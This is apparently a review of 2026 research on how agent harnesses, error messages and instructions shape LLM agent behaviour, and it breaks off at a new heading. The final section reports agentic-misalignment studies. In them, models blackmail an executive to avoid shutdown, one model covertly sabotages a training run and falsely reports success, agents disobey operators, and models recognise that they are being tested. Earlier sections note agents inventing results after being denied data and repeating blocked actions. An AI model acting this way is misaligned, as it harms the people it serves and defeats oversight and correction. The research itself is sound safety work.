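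Anthropic says that models use the countdown to set priorities and finish gracefully, but its documentation gives no measurements. It doesn't show whether the newer models also finish too early when the count gets low, or whether they would ignore it as the agents in Ramp's experiment did. Developers who can't rely on the countdown can cap spending instead if their agents run on Anthropic's servers. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a cap that pauses the session when the cost reaches a set amount. Like other forms of enforcement, the cap works even if the model ignores its budget, but it can't make the agent finish its most important work before the money runs out.

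## Reports of errors, repairs and blocked actions

When an agent's command fails, the harness can show the agent the raw error, a summary, or only the result of an automatic repair. If the harness blocks a command, the agent never sees what the command would have done. In *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, Yi and Song ask whether these choices change what a model believes about its task when the model and task stay the same. Their method is original, but several other studies, which vary error messages and measure what agents do next, provide stronger evidence.

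### Six ways to report the same events

Yi and Song compare a raw harness, which shows everything, with five others.

| Harness | What the model sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The unfiltered result of every action | Nothing |
| Structured | Parsed error traces, selected test results, explicit intermediate states | The original terminal output |
| Risk-gated | A notice that a high-risk action broke a policy and did not run | What the action would have done |
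| Repair-heavy | The state after an automatic retry, patch or rollback | Most of the failure that came before it |
| Verification-selective | Strong checks on some states, and a label such as "unverified" on the rest | The results of the skipped checks |
| Cost-aware | The checks that the remaining budget allows | The results of expensive checks |

One of the test tasks includes a command that destroys data, as a trap. The model predicts that the command itself will cause the failure when it runs in the raw harness, but predicts a policy violation when it runs in the risk-gated harness. Its estimated chance of success also changes. A benchmark score would not show this difference if the task ended the same way in both cases.

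### The belief rollout

To measure beliefs, Yi and Song have the model fill in a form with 15 fields. The model rates its progress, the current risk and how recoverable the situation is. It also names the most likely kind of failure, lists the constraints it knows about, those it has satisfied and those it has violated, gives seven numerical forecasts, such as the probability of success, and recommends a next action. The model then receives its completed form and the evidence from the harness, and fills in a new form for the next step. Yi and Song call the whole sequence a belief rollout.

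The model doesn't carry out the actions it recommends. The paper's formal definition includes a response from the environment at each step, but the published procedure has no step that executes an action, and Yi and Song call the trajectory imagined. A five-step rollout is therefore a forecast of the model's beliefs five steps later.

Yi and Song compare the last form from each harness with the last form from the raw harness, using five distances between 0 and 1.

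| Distance | What it compares | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D_{\text{cat}}$ | Progress, risk and recoverability | Average gap between the ratings, as a share of the largest possible gap | 0.30 |
| $D_{\text{fail}}$ | Expected kind of failure | 0 if the labels match, 1 if they differ | 0.15 |
| $D_{\text{set}}$ | Constraints | Share of all listed constraints that the two forms don't have in common | 0.25 |
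| $D_{\text{num}}$ | Numerical forecasts | Average gap, scaled to each forecast's range | 0.25 |
| $D_{\text{act}}$ | Recommended action | 0 if the first eight tokens match, 1 if they differ | 0.05 |

They then sort the distances into two groups. Arrival divergence covers constraints and actions, which can differ as soon as the harness changes. Growth divergence covers the ratings, the expected failure and the forecasts, which can keep changing as the rollout continues:

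$$D_{\text{arrival}} = \frac{0.25\,D_{\text{set}} + 0.05\,D_{\text{act}}}{0.30} \qquad D_{\text{growth}} = \frac{0.30\,D_{\text{cat}} + 0.15\,D_{\text{fail}} + 0.25\,D_{\text{num}}}{0.70}$$

The overall belief divergence is 0.30 times the arrival divergence plus 0.70 times the growth divergence. Between the raw and structured harnesses at five steps, arrival divergence was 0.998 and growth divergence was 0.257, so overall divergence was 0.479. Arrival divergence contributed 0.299 of that, or more than 60%.

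### Results on three benchmarks

The main experiment uses HIBench-Code, a set of eight small coding tasks that Yi and Song wrote. They ran every harness on every task with three random seeds. They later repeated the experiment with the same kinds of task, harnesses and model while studying longer rollouts. The table gives the divergence from the raw harness at five steps.

| Harness | Arrival | Growth | Overall | Overall in the repeat |
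|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.998 | 0.257 | 0.479 | 0.457 |
| Risk-gated | 0.999 | 0.154 | 0.408 | 0.365 |
| Repair-heavy | 0.997 | 0.147 | 0.402 | 0.379 |
| Verification-selective | 0.996 | 0.151 | 0.404 | 0.413 |
| Cost-aware | 0.997 | 0.164 | 0.414 | 0.381 |

Growth divergence doesn't rise steadily with the number of steps. For the risk-gated harness, it was 0.142 at one step, 0.179 at three, 0.154 at five and 0.158 at eight. Yi and Song prove that it can't fall on average when a harness blocks actions, but they assume that the expected change at each step is never negative, which is nearly the same as the conclusion.

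On a small sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, overall divergence at five steps was 0.373 for the structured harness and 0.383 for the risk-gated one. The expected kind of failure changed most clearly. The risk-gated and raw harnesses led to different labels for it in 40% of comparisons at three steps and 80% at five, though each figure comes from only about ten comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, divergence at five steps ranged from 0.360 to 0.421.

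Yi and Song then took larger samples from both benchmarks and found much higher values, between 0.613 and 0.671 on SWE-bench Verified and between 0.495 and 0.640 on Terminal-Bench. The harnesses and rollout lengths were the same or similar, so the increase of more than half would have to come from the different choice of tasks. They don't explain the increase, so the absolute size of any of these figures is hard to interpret.

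### The missing baseline

Arrival divergence was already above 0.99 after a single step for every harness. This may be because the harnesses immediately give the model a different picture of its constraints and options, or because the measure mostly detects differences in wording. Before comparing constraints, Yi and Song convert them to lower case and tidy the spaces, but they don't match constraints that mean the same thing. "All tests must pass" and "the tests must pass" would count as completely different.

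The recommended actions suggest that much of the difference between harnesses is in wording. In the repeated experiment, the action distance averaged exactly 1 at every rollout length, so no two harnesses ever led to recommendations with the same first eight tokens. But when Yi and Song sorted the recommendations into six broad kinds, such as reading files or running tests, only 32% differed in kind for the repair-heavy harness and 60% for the structured one.

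Yi and Song do not report the distance between two runs of the raw harness on the same task. This is an obvious check, and they could calculate it from the three seeds they already have. The appendix proves that the divergence between a harness and itself is zero, but the proof compares a form with itself, not with a second run.

Without a comparison between two raw runs, we can't tell how much of the divergence the harness caused. If two raw runs differed by 0.99 in arrival and 0.15 in growth, the experiment would have found no effect for most of the harnesses. The main exception would be the structured harness. Some evidence supports a real effect there, since it had the highest overall divergence at five and eight steps in both the original experiment and the repeat. The order of the other four means little, because they were within 0.012 of each other at five steps, while the figure for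 the risk-gated harness changed by 0.043 when Yi and Song repeated the experiment.

The forecasts also aren't tied to what would really have happened. Yi and Song checked whether an early forecast of failure agreed with the model's own final form, and agreement varied widely between harnesses. Given two rollouts, only one of which ended in an imagined failure, the early forecast ranked that one as more likely to fail 96% of the time with the risk-gated harness, 52% with the structured harness and 17% with the cost-aware one. Chance is 50%. "Belief" may be too strong a word for something that changes this much within one imagined sequence. Yi and Song don't name the model, so readers can't tell whether the results apply to current models.

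### From beliefs to recommended actions

A change in beliefs matters more if it changes what the agent does. Yi and Song took 840 pairs of steps from HIBench-Code and checked whether pairs with higher growth divergence disagreed more often about which of the six broad kinds of action to take next. The recommended actions were of different kinds in 28.0% of pairs in the quarter with the lowest growth divergence, and in 59.5% of pairs in the quarter with the highest.

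We would expect this correlation if the harness changes beliefs and beliefs change actions, but chance could also produce it. The model writes its beliefs and its recommendation in the same form, so an unusual sample is likely to differ in both. The lowest quarter of pairs has growth divergence up to 0.472, so the average across all pairs must be at least 0.75 × 0.472 = 0.354. Puzzlingly, no average in the main HIBench-Code results is higher than 0.257.

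Yi and Song also report that the risk-gated harness blocked 60 high-risk steps across 45 rollouts on risky Terminal-Bench tasks. After 42 of these blocks (70%), the model proposed a risky action of the same class within the next three steps. They conclude that a block can stop an action without removing the tendency to try it. However, they chose these tasks because the expected next action was a destructive command, such as deleting files or force-pushing code, so proposing another one may have been the only way to finish the task. A comparison with a more informative notice would show whether the report of the block made any difference.

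### Restoring hidden evidence

The proposed remedy, Belief-Invariant World-Modeling, requires no training. It first restores evidence that a harness has hidden by logging blocked actions and the reasons for them, listing each failure and repair separately, marking which states the harness has checked, and trying risky actions in a sandbox to find out what they would have done. It then aligns the views from the five harnesses by taking a vote on the ratings and averaging the numbers.

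Restoring the evidence moved the model's beliefs further from those formed with the raw harness. Growth divergence rose from 0.154 to 0.344 for the risk-gated harness and from 0.147 to 0.373 for the repair-heavy one. Yi and Song count this as a success because it shows that the added evidence affects beliefs. But the raw harness already shows failures in full, so restoring them in the other harnesses should arguably bring beliefs closer together. They respond that the raw view doesn't necessarily contain the same reconstructed evidence. The model may also give different answers simply because the input is longer and in a new format.

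Alignment reduced divergence by only 0.014 to 0.036. Some of that reduction is guaranteed by arithmetic, because the average of several forecasts can't be further from a reference value than the individual forecasts are on average. Two tables also give different values for divergence without the remedy. The values are 0.154 and 0.487 for the risk-gated harness, a gap nine times as large as the biggest effect of alignment, and 0.257 and 0.312 for the structured harness. Yi and Song don't test whether either half of the remedy helps an agent complete its task.

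### The wording of an error message

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, measure the actions agents actually take. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to outside services. Many of these services return error messages written for human programmers, who can open a terminal or wait a minute, while some agents can only call the tools they have.

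Xu and Wu replayed tasks up to a chosen tool call, made that call fail, and let the agent continue from the same saved state with one of six error texts. One text was "Operation failed." The other five gave the cause, and four of those added a next step. Xu and Wu tested five OpenAI models on 168 scenarios, running each scenario three times with each error text, for a total of 15,120 trials. They counted an agent as having recovered if it left every service in the correct state at the end of the turn.

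The text of the error message made little difference to recovery when the agent had made the mistake itself, for example by leaving out a required field, but a large difference when the cause lay elsewhere. For the agent's own mistakes, recovery stayed within four percentage points of the rate with "Operation failed", probably because the agent could see the mistake in its call. The table gives average recovery in percent.

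| Text returned | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61 | 0 | 59 |
| Cause only | 82 | 0 | 5 |
| Cause, plus a correct but vague step | 84 | 28 | 6 |
| Cause, plus a correct step that names the tool to call | 84 | 53 | 88 |
| Cause, plus a wrong step that the agent can take | 81 | 0 | 66 |
| Cause, plus a step that the agent can't take | 45 | 0 | 8 |

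In these results, both information and instructions had large effects. When a login had expired, reporting the cause of the failure raised recovery by 21 points, and adding the right instruction raised it little further. Reporting a rate limit lowered recovery by 54 points, because agents told about the limit stopped, while agents told only that something had failed often tried again. Adding an instruction to repeat the named call then raised recovery by 83 points. Reporting a missing permission had no effect without an instruction.

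This is evidence against a general rule that information matters more. But the instructions also contained information. "Call the tool again" implies that the call could now work, which "rate limit reached" does not. Xu and Wu also didn't test an instruction without the cause, one of the four combinations needed to separate the effects completely.

An instruction that the agent couldn't follow harmed the largest model most. When its login had expired, GPT-6 Astra recovered 75% of the time if the message gave only the cause. If the message also asked it to run a terminal command, it recovered 6% of the time, although it had a login tool and had used the necessary credentials earlier. The same sentence lowered GPT-5.5's recovery rate by only 18 percentage points. In most of its failures, GPT-6 Astra left the repair to the user. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models give more weight to written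 instructions, which fits OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra. If so, the relative influence of information and instructions will change from one generation of models to the next.

A harness can remove the harmful sentence from an error message. When Xu and Wu had a small model delete every suggested step and keep the cause of the error, average recovery after the message with the terminal command returned to 82%. The same filter would be a mistake for rate limits and missing permissions, where agents needed the message to state the correct step.

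The scoring counts stopping as a failure, which is debatable. In the experiment, the repeated call always succeeded at once, but a real service might reject it again or penalise the caller. An agent that reports a missing permission to the user instead of logging in again may also be doing what its developer wants.

### The place of an error in the conversation

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, kept the content of an error report fixed and changed how it reached the model. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their software always gives the same output for the same input, so differences between conditions can't come from random sampling. This avoids the problem caused by Yi and Song's missing baseline.

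An error normally appears in the result of the failed tool call. Woo and colleagues found that when a temporary error meant the model should repeat the call, five of the first six models tested did so in at most 37% of cases. They then removed the failed call and its result, and described the failure in a note in the user's message instead. With this change, the same five models acted correctly almost every time when they could retry the call or fix the error, without being told what to do. However, the change also made two models less likely to stop when an error couldn't be fixed.

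The researchers also added one sentence of guidance for each kind of error. For errors that no further call could fix, it told the agent to inform the user. With the same note and guidance, Llama-3.3-70B behaved very differently depending on the surrounding conversation:

- It stopped in 95% of cases when the researchers left the conversation unchanged and added no note.
- It stopped in 2% when they removed the failed call and attached the note to the user's original request.
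- It stopped in 100% when they kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it.

Stronger wording didn't solve this problem. When Woo and colleagues added "Do not call any tool again" to the note, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B still didn't stop in any of 60 cases. A new user message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60. The other models showed almost no average difference between the two positions, so this sensitivity to position seems specific to the Llama models.

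Improving an agent's next step doesn't always improve its final result. Woo and colleagues built a version of the harness layer that detects errors and adds the note automatically. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with broken tools, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for large ones, but it made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. The layer recognises errors by their wording, and on ToolMaze it gave the correct guidance for only 30% of them.

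### What agents do after a refusal

Agents often try a blocked action again, and a record of the failure can make this more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures the effect in small language models that choose between four actions. The probability of choosing an action rose from 0.06 before it was tried to 0.54 after its failure entered the context. The record shows that the action failed, but it also contains the action's exact text, which the model tends to copy. Deleting the record doesn't help, because the model then has the same input as before and makes the same choice. It is better to describe the failure without repeating the action's text.

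The opposite happened in the purchasing project, where erasing the agent's own record of a finished step made it far more likely to repeat that step. The purchasing agent was a much larger model, and its record showed a success. The larger models that Woo and colleagues tested also tended to retry failed calls too rarely when they should have, so the copying effect may not be equally strong in all agents.

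Explaining why a call was blocked may not stop an agent from repeating it. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeat a blocked call and receive the same explanation each time, partly because the model that judges their calls can't see the earlier blocked attempts. In one run, an agent cycled through the same three calls for 40 turns, then went back to them after the harness told it to finish. MENTOR's own harness suggests an exact call that the rules allow after each block.

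*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of refusal message in a system that checks each action an agent proposes against formal rules. The agents were five Qwen models doing simulated customer service. When an action was blocked, one version of the harness reported only that it had not run. The other also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

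| After a refusal | Refusal only | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | 620 | 526 |
| Actions that later went through correctly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The fuller message reduced repeated attempts and helped agents meet the missing requirement more often, but the difference in completed tasks could easily be due to chance. Recovery remained rare, partly because some blocked actions had no permissible version. Sankar and colleagues didn't test the message's rule, which is mostly information, separately from its hint, which is an instruction.

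An agent that is denied access to data may invent results, which can be worse than wasting a call. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service, then had the service deny access. They ran the tasks with two models, with and without an added note that repeated the error and told the agent to inform the user. Without the note, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs, and in 5 of 12 it wrote a results file, which it must have made up because it had no data. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never invented a result. The instruction to inform the user may explain much of this improvement.

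## Experiments that change the written instructions

Most of the experiments so far changed the information an agent received, or changed information and instructions together. Instructions could look weak in such experiments only because few researchers tested good ones. Several studies from 2026 rewrote the instructions but kept the model, tools and tasks the same, and some of the resulting differences exceed 20 percentage points. All of these studies face the difficulty that detailed instructions usually contain facts about the task, so the information rarely stays completely fixed.

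### Light, balanced and strict instructions

Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested whether a more structured harness makes an agent more reliable and whether stronger models need less structure, as many developers assume. The tests used HEAT-24, a set of 24 small tasks in an artificial folder of 12 files. Six models attempted every task once at each of three levels of instruction, for a total of 432 runs. An automatic check of the folder determined whether each run had succeeded.

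The light instructions contain little beyond the task. The balanced ones add a four-step process and a list of files the agent may change. The strict ones set explicit success criteria and specify how to verify the work.

| Model | Cho's capability tier | Tasks solved, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Frontier, chat | 9 fewer with balanced than with light, 7 fewer with strict |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Frontier, reasoning | 18 with balanced, 22 with strict |
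| GPT-OSS-120B | Strong open model | 23 with light, 23 with balanced, 21 with strict |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Small | 22 at every level |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Small | Most with balanced |
| Llama 3.2 | Small | 1 with balanced, 5 with strict |

Gemini's verified success rate fell by 38 percentage points with the balanced instructions and 29 with the strict ones. Most of the extra failures broke the required output format, and none was a wrong answer. When the prompt described a process at length, the model tended to put explanations around its answer, and a harness that accepted only bare JSON (a format for structured data) rejected these replies. Cho suggests placing the format rules at the very end of the prompt or having the harness extract the JSON from a longer reply. Either change might remove much of the drop, just as lenient scoring of stray booking lines narrowed the gaps in the purchasing project.

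Small models failed differently. With light instructions, Qwen3.5 2B often acted on the wrong file. The balanced instructions reduced this problem, and the strict ones overloaded the model. But the list of permitted files may have helped by giving the model information, since "Change only these files" implies that the solution lies in one of them. Success criteria similarly indicate what the checker will accept. Because the information changed with the level of instruction, an improvement can't be credited to the instructions alone. Gemini's result is easier to interpret because Gemini received more information and still did worse.

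With only 24 runs per score, an observed rate of 58% is compatible with a true rate between about 37% and 78%, according to Cho. Chance would rarely produce a fall of nine tasks, but it could easily produce Qwen3.5-122B's gain of four or GPT-OSS-120B's loss of two. Cho's main conclusion is that the need for structure doesn't decline steadily as models improve. Much of the evidence for this comes from Qwen3.5-122B, which weakens the conclusion. Three of the four tiers also contain only one model, and Cho proposed the distinction between chat and reasoning models after seeing the results. The small models ran with a context window of 4,096 tokens, which may have put the longer prompts at a disadvantage.

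Qwen3.5-122B took 23 seconds per task with the strict instructions, 35 with the light ones and 39 with the balanced ones. Cho attributes this to explicit constraints shortening the model's reasoning. That is plausible, but time is an indirect measure of how much the model reasons, and the experiment didn't examine the reasoning itself.

### Six versions of the same instructions

In *HarnessMinusMinus*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment that separates the content of instructions from their length. The paper mainly describes a way to save tokens by reusing an agent's earlier decisions, but they switched that mechanism off for this experiment, so only the instructions differed.

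The tasks come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a house in which an agent might have to find an egg, heat it and put it in the fridge. They fall into six families, such as heating an object or moving two objects of the same kind. The agent was Qwen3.5-9B without a separate reasoning phase. It saw only the two most recent steps of its history and could take at most 50 steps per task. Its instructions were one paragraph for the task's family and one of general guidance.

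Jiang and colleagues tested all four combinations of the two paragraphs and two controls. One control replaced the family paragraph with another family's. The other replaced the instructions with neutral symbols, and the software checked before every call that the whole prompt had the same number of tokens as the original. Each version ran three times on the same 2,133 tasks, and the table gives the averages.

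| Instructions | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 65.7% | 31,400 |
| Family paragraph only | 62.0% | 28,700 |
| General paragraph only | 49.2% | 38,900 |
| General paragraph and another family's paragraph | 48.3% | 43,300 |
| Neither paragraph | 41.7% | 34,100 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 41.4% | 43,300 |

The appendix reports each difference as the full instructions minus the reduced version. A positive number beside "w/o general guidance" therefore means the agent did worse without that guidance.

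The family paragraph added 20.3 points by itself and 16.5 when the general paragraph was also present, for a main effect of 18.4 points. The general paragraph added 7.5 points by itself and 3.7 when the family paragraph was also present, for a main effect of 5.6. The interaction is −3.8 points, so their benefits overlap slightly. The general paragraph's smaller benefit is probably real too, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing it from the full instructions excluded zero in all three repetitions.

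Length by itself made almost no difference to success. Adding neutral text changed the score by no more than half a point, though the agent used about 9,000 more tokens per task. With both paragraphs of useful instructions, the agent made about 27 model calls per task, compared with 36 without them, and used fewer tokens overall despite the added length.

The mismatched paragraph is a more demanding control than the neutral symbols, which are easy to ignore. It reads like real guidance, but for the wrong household task. Adding it to the general paragraph lowered success by about 1 point, while adding the right paragraph raised it by 16.5 points. The benefit therefore depended on the guidance matching the task. The wrong guidance did so little harm that it is a little surprising, and the agent may have recognised that it didn't apply.

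Jiang and colleagues also found gains with instructions from two automatic optimisers, SkillOpt and AutoSaddler. In the first repetition, these raised success from 42.3% to 63.3% and 61.7% respectively, compared with 66.2% for the team's own instructions. SkillOpt's instructions used over 100,000 tokens per task, so similar gains can require very different numbers of tokens.

The agent's observations, tools and history stayed the same throughout, and no version of the instructions included its progress through the task, so in that sense the state information was fixed. But the information about the simulated house probably varied with the instructions. These came from earlier optimisation on other tasks in the same simulation, and guidance on heating food could easily include the fact that a microwave heats it. The mismatched paragraph can't separate the effect of such facts from the effect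 of orders, because both would be useless if they concerned the wrong task family.

### Instructions and a program that tracks the state

Earlier experiments in the same report suggest that the value of these instructions depends heavily on the rest of the harness. On 134 other ALFWorld tasks, Jiang and colleagues combined the model with a handwritten program that recorded what the agent had picked up, heated and put down. When the record indicated a suitable action, the program could take it without calling the model. This combination averaged 98.3% success with the written instructions and 97.5% without them. An agent with the instructions but no such program averaged 68.2% on the same tasks.

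The instructions thus added about 24 points for the unaided agent but less than one point when the program was also used, though the two estimates come from different sets of tasks. The program chose many of the actions itself, so its success is weak evidence of how a model responds to state information. A fairer test would show the model the program's record and let it make every decision.

### Where instructions made little difference

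Length controls can also expose instructions whose content seems to help but doesn't. In a pilot study of 40 questions about images, Jiang and colleagues added guidance on basing answers on the picture, and accuracy rose from 62.5% to 65.0%. Generic instructions of the same length also gave 65.0%, and the model answered the same questions correctly.

In small experiments, an added instruction can appear to help or hurt by chance. On 18 command-line tasks, an instruction to check file paths and save every requested output raised the number solved from 10 to 14. In another comparison on the same tasks, a different added instruction lowered the number from 14 to 10. The scores without the added instruction also differed by four tasks between the two comparisons, so much of either change could come from variation between runs or small changes in the set-up. Cho's experiment isn't much larger,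 which is another reason to treat its smaller differences as provisional.

### Instructions for the first few steps

Even good instructions might work better if they covered only the first steps of a task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this partial harnessing in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*. In their example, they divided the solution to a Terminal-Bench scheduling task into ten steps. An agent given only the first three (read the inputs, identify feasible sizes, select shared shapes) finished the task with its own plan. An agent given all ten kept revising its intermediate decisions and never reached the final steps.

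Their explanation is that every prescribed step carries some risk but also leaves less for the agent to work out. Suppose the agent completes each prescribed step successfully with probability $q$, and can finish whatever remains after $m$ steps with probability $p_m$. Its chance of completing the whole task is

$$P(m) = q^m\,p_m$$

Prescribing another step helps only if $p_{m+1}/p_m$ is greater than $1/q$. In an invented example, $q = 0.95$ and the agent's chance of finishing alone, $p_m$, is 50% at the start, 85% after three steps and 88% after four. The overall chance of success is then 50% with no prescribed steps, 73% with three and 72% with four. With all ten steps prescribed, the agent has nothing left to plan, but its overall chance is only $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. A more capable agent has a higher $p_m$ from the start, so it does best with fewer prescribed steps.

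The calculation assumes that later instructions don't affect earlier steps. This may well be false, because an agent that receives the whole workflow in its prompt can read step nine while working on step two. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer prompts can change behaviour at earlier steps.

The practical evidence is thin, because the comparison of three steps with ten is a case study of a single task. GLM-5, the model that carried out the tasks in the larger experiment, solves this task 80% of the time on the benchmark's official leaderboard, so a workflow could lower that rate much more than raise it. The two versions also differed in the information they gave. The steps came from a solution, and "select shared shapes" reveals part of how that solution works, so the short version may have kept the most useful hint and dropped mainly procedure.

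The larger experiment varied the number of steps in workflows that always covered the whole task. One model wrote workflows of one to ten steps for 32 Terminal-Bench tasks, and GLM-5 followed each workflow once. Success was highest with six steps. This experiment controlled the information in the workflows better, because the planning model saw only the task description and was told not to invent results, though it could still add its own general knowledge. With 32 runs per length, each success rate has a standard error of up to about 9 percentage points, so the best number of steps is uncertain. The experiment also had no condition without a workflow, so it can't show that any of these workflows helped.

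*Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (2026) is a partial counterexample. Its agents operated visualisation software through the screen. When they were given a task one step at a time, they passed about 60% to 65% of the steps and used fewer tokens and less time than when they attempted the full task. Their main weakness seems to have been planning long sequences, which step-by-step instructions make unnecessary. But passing a step is much easier than completing a whole task. If each step succeeded 62% of the time independently, a five-step task would succeed only 9% of the time. Receiving one step at a time also gives the agent state information, because it shows where the agent is in the task.

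### Instructions that conflict with the evidence

Wang, Li and colleagues also tested how different kinds of guidance affect how often models invent claims. A model had to analyse a chart it couldn't see, using an incomplete text version of the data. The researchers added up to ten rules to the prompt, some requiring various kinds of analysis and others requiring the model to respect the limits of the information it had. A second model then judged whether each answer contained unsupported claims.

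With more rules of the first kind, the share of answers containing unsupported claims rose from 20% to nearly 90%. It stayed near 35% with rules about the limits of the evidence, and a random mixture gave results in between. Each point covers only about 18 answers, so the two kinds of guidance probably started from different levels by chance, but the rise to nearly 90% is much too large to be noise.

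The chart data never changed, so this comes close to varying the instructions alone, although the cautious rules also included a reminder that the model's view was incomplete, which is a fact rather than an instruction. Every version of the prompt already included instructions to state what could and couldn't be inferred and to avoid inventing unsupported details, but these failed once enough other rules required analysis that the data couldn't support. The model gave single answers without tools, and an agent that could open the chart might have met the same requirements honestly.

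To describe such effects, the researchers compare how strongly guidance favours courses of action that can still succeed with how strongly it favours those that can't. The ratio of the two multiplies the odds of success. A ratio of 3 raises a 50% chance of success to 75%, and a ratio of 1/3 lowers it to 25%. This helps explain why the same amount of guidance can help or harm. It doesn't predict which will happen, because nobody can calculate the ratio without already knowing which actions lead to success.

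### When instructions have large effects

Instructions help most when they supply a procedure or standard that the model lacks but can follow. The household agent was a small model that answered without reasoning first, and it could immediately use the paragraph for its task family. In the purchasing project, the one-sentence rule against repeating steps gave reasoning agents a standard they lacked. In the chemistry experiments, however, the models were told to explore, which they probably couldn't do unaided.

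Added instructions cause large harmful effects when they compete with the task's other requirements. Gemini's explanations broke the output format, and the demands for chart analysis outweighed the need for evidence. GPT-6 Astra's response to unusable advice in error messages showed that more capable models aren't necessarily safer.

These experiments rule out the idea that instructions generally matter little. They can't show whether information matters more, because none of them tested good and bad instructions both with and without the same state information. Such a test could also easily mislead. In the household experiment, anyone who tested only the mismatched paragraph would have concluded that detailed guidance was worthless, although the right paragraph of the same kind added more than 16 points.

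## Information about replacement, testing and other agents' conduct

Most of the facts in the earlier experiments helped an agent do its job, such as which steps were finished or why a call had failed. An agent's input can also contain facts about its situation, such as that the company plans to replace it, that a teammate has cheated and got away with it, or that the whole task is a test. These facts mainly affect what an agent is willing to do, not what it is able to do. An experimenter can change them without changing the instructions, so they are a good way to test the effect of information by itself.

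### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) describes experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known one, the model plays Alex, an email agent at a fictional company called Summit Bridge, and its system prompt gives it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. From the company's emails, the agent learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and replace it, and that he is having an affair. The agent has no instruction to blackmail anyone, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

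The researchers varied whether the emails revealed a plan to replace the agent (the threat) and whether the company's new strategy went against the agent's goal (goal conflict). The threat alone was enough to make models blackmail Johnson. In a related scenario, goal conflict alone was enough to make models leak confidential documents. With neither, the harmful behaviour essentially disappeared. The threat is the cleaner test of how information affects behaviour, because goal conflict depends on the goal in the system prompt as well as on the emails.

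The researchers also added explicit prohibitions to the system prompt, including an order not to use personal affairs as leverage. Blackmail became less common but did not stop. Removing both the threat and the conflict nearly eliminated it, but this is an uneven comparison between the effects of information and instructions. Without the threat or the conflict, the agent has no reason to blackmail anyone, whereas a prohibition leaves the reason in place and has to outweigh it.

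In another version, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The model reached these conclusions itself, so they may not have caused the difference. More careful reasoning might make the model more likely both to notice that the scenario is artificial and to reject blackmail.

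The rates also don't estimate how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic stressed that it had designed the tests to force this behaviour by limiting the models' choices.

### How later models respond

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. The scenario still contains the same threat, so how a model responds to it depends largely on the model's training.

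Anthropic's training experiments support this. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes. Training it on examples of good behaviour in very similar situations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. The model trained on this smaller set also did better on a broader assessment, which makes it less likely that it had just learned to recognise one kind of trap.

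However, the perfect scores are hard to interpret, because recent models often recognise the scenarios as tests. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it chose not to publish the model's full results on these tests. According to the system card (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks), which the programmer Willison quotes, the model had often written that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations of this kind.

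In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in newer models. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company on a project to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent reads in workplace messages that it has already objected twice, that the project lead has overruled it and restricted its posting rights, and that the training run will start at 22:00. The objections are part of the history the scenario supplies, and the agent never made them.

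In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the training run would apply only zeros, then reported that the training had gone normally. It admitted the change when the project lead asked direct questions. Each of 12 models went through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did. Many models interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

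Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The rates also come from a single fixed scenario, so they can't be used to tell which facts prompted the interference.

In another of their scenarios, evidence of fraud led the agent to disobey instructions in some runs but not in others. A founder who is closing his company asks GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money they will receive, and the company's files contain evidence that he has paid himself $35,000. In one run, the agent sent the notices and later removed the line recording the payment when he asked. In another, it refused to send the misleading notice. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors even though the founder had told it to stop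 taking actions.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

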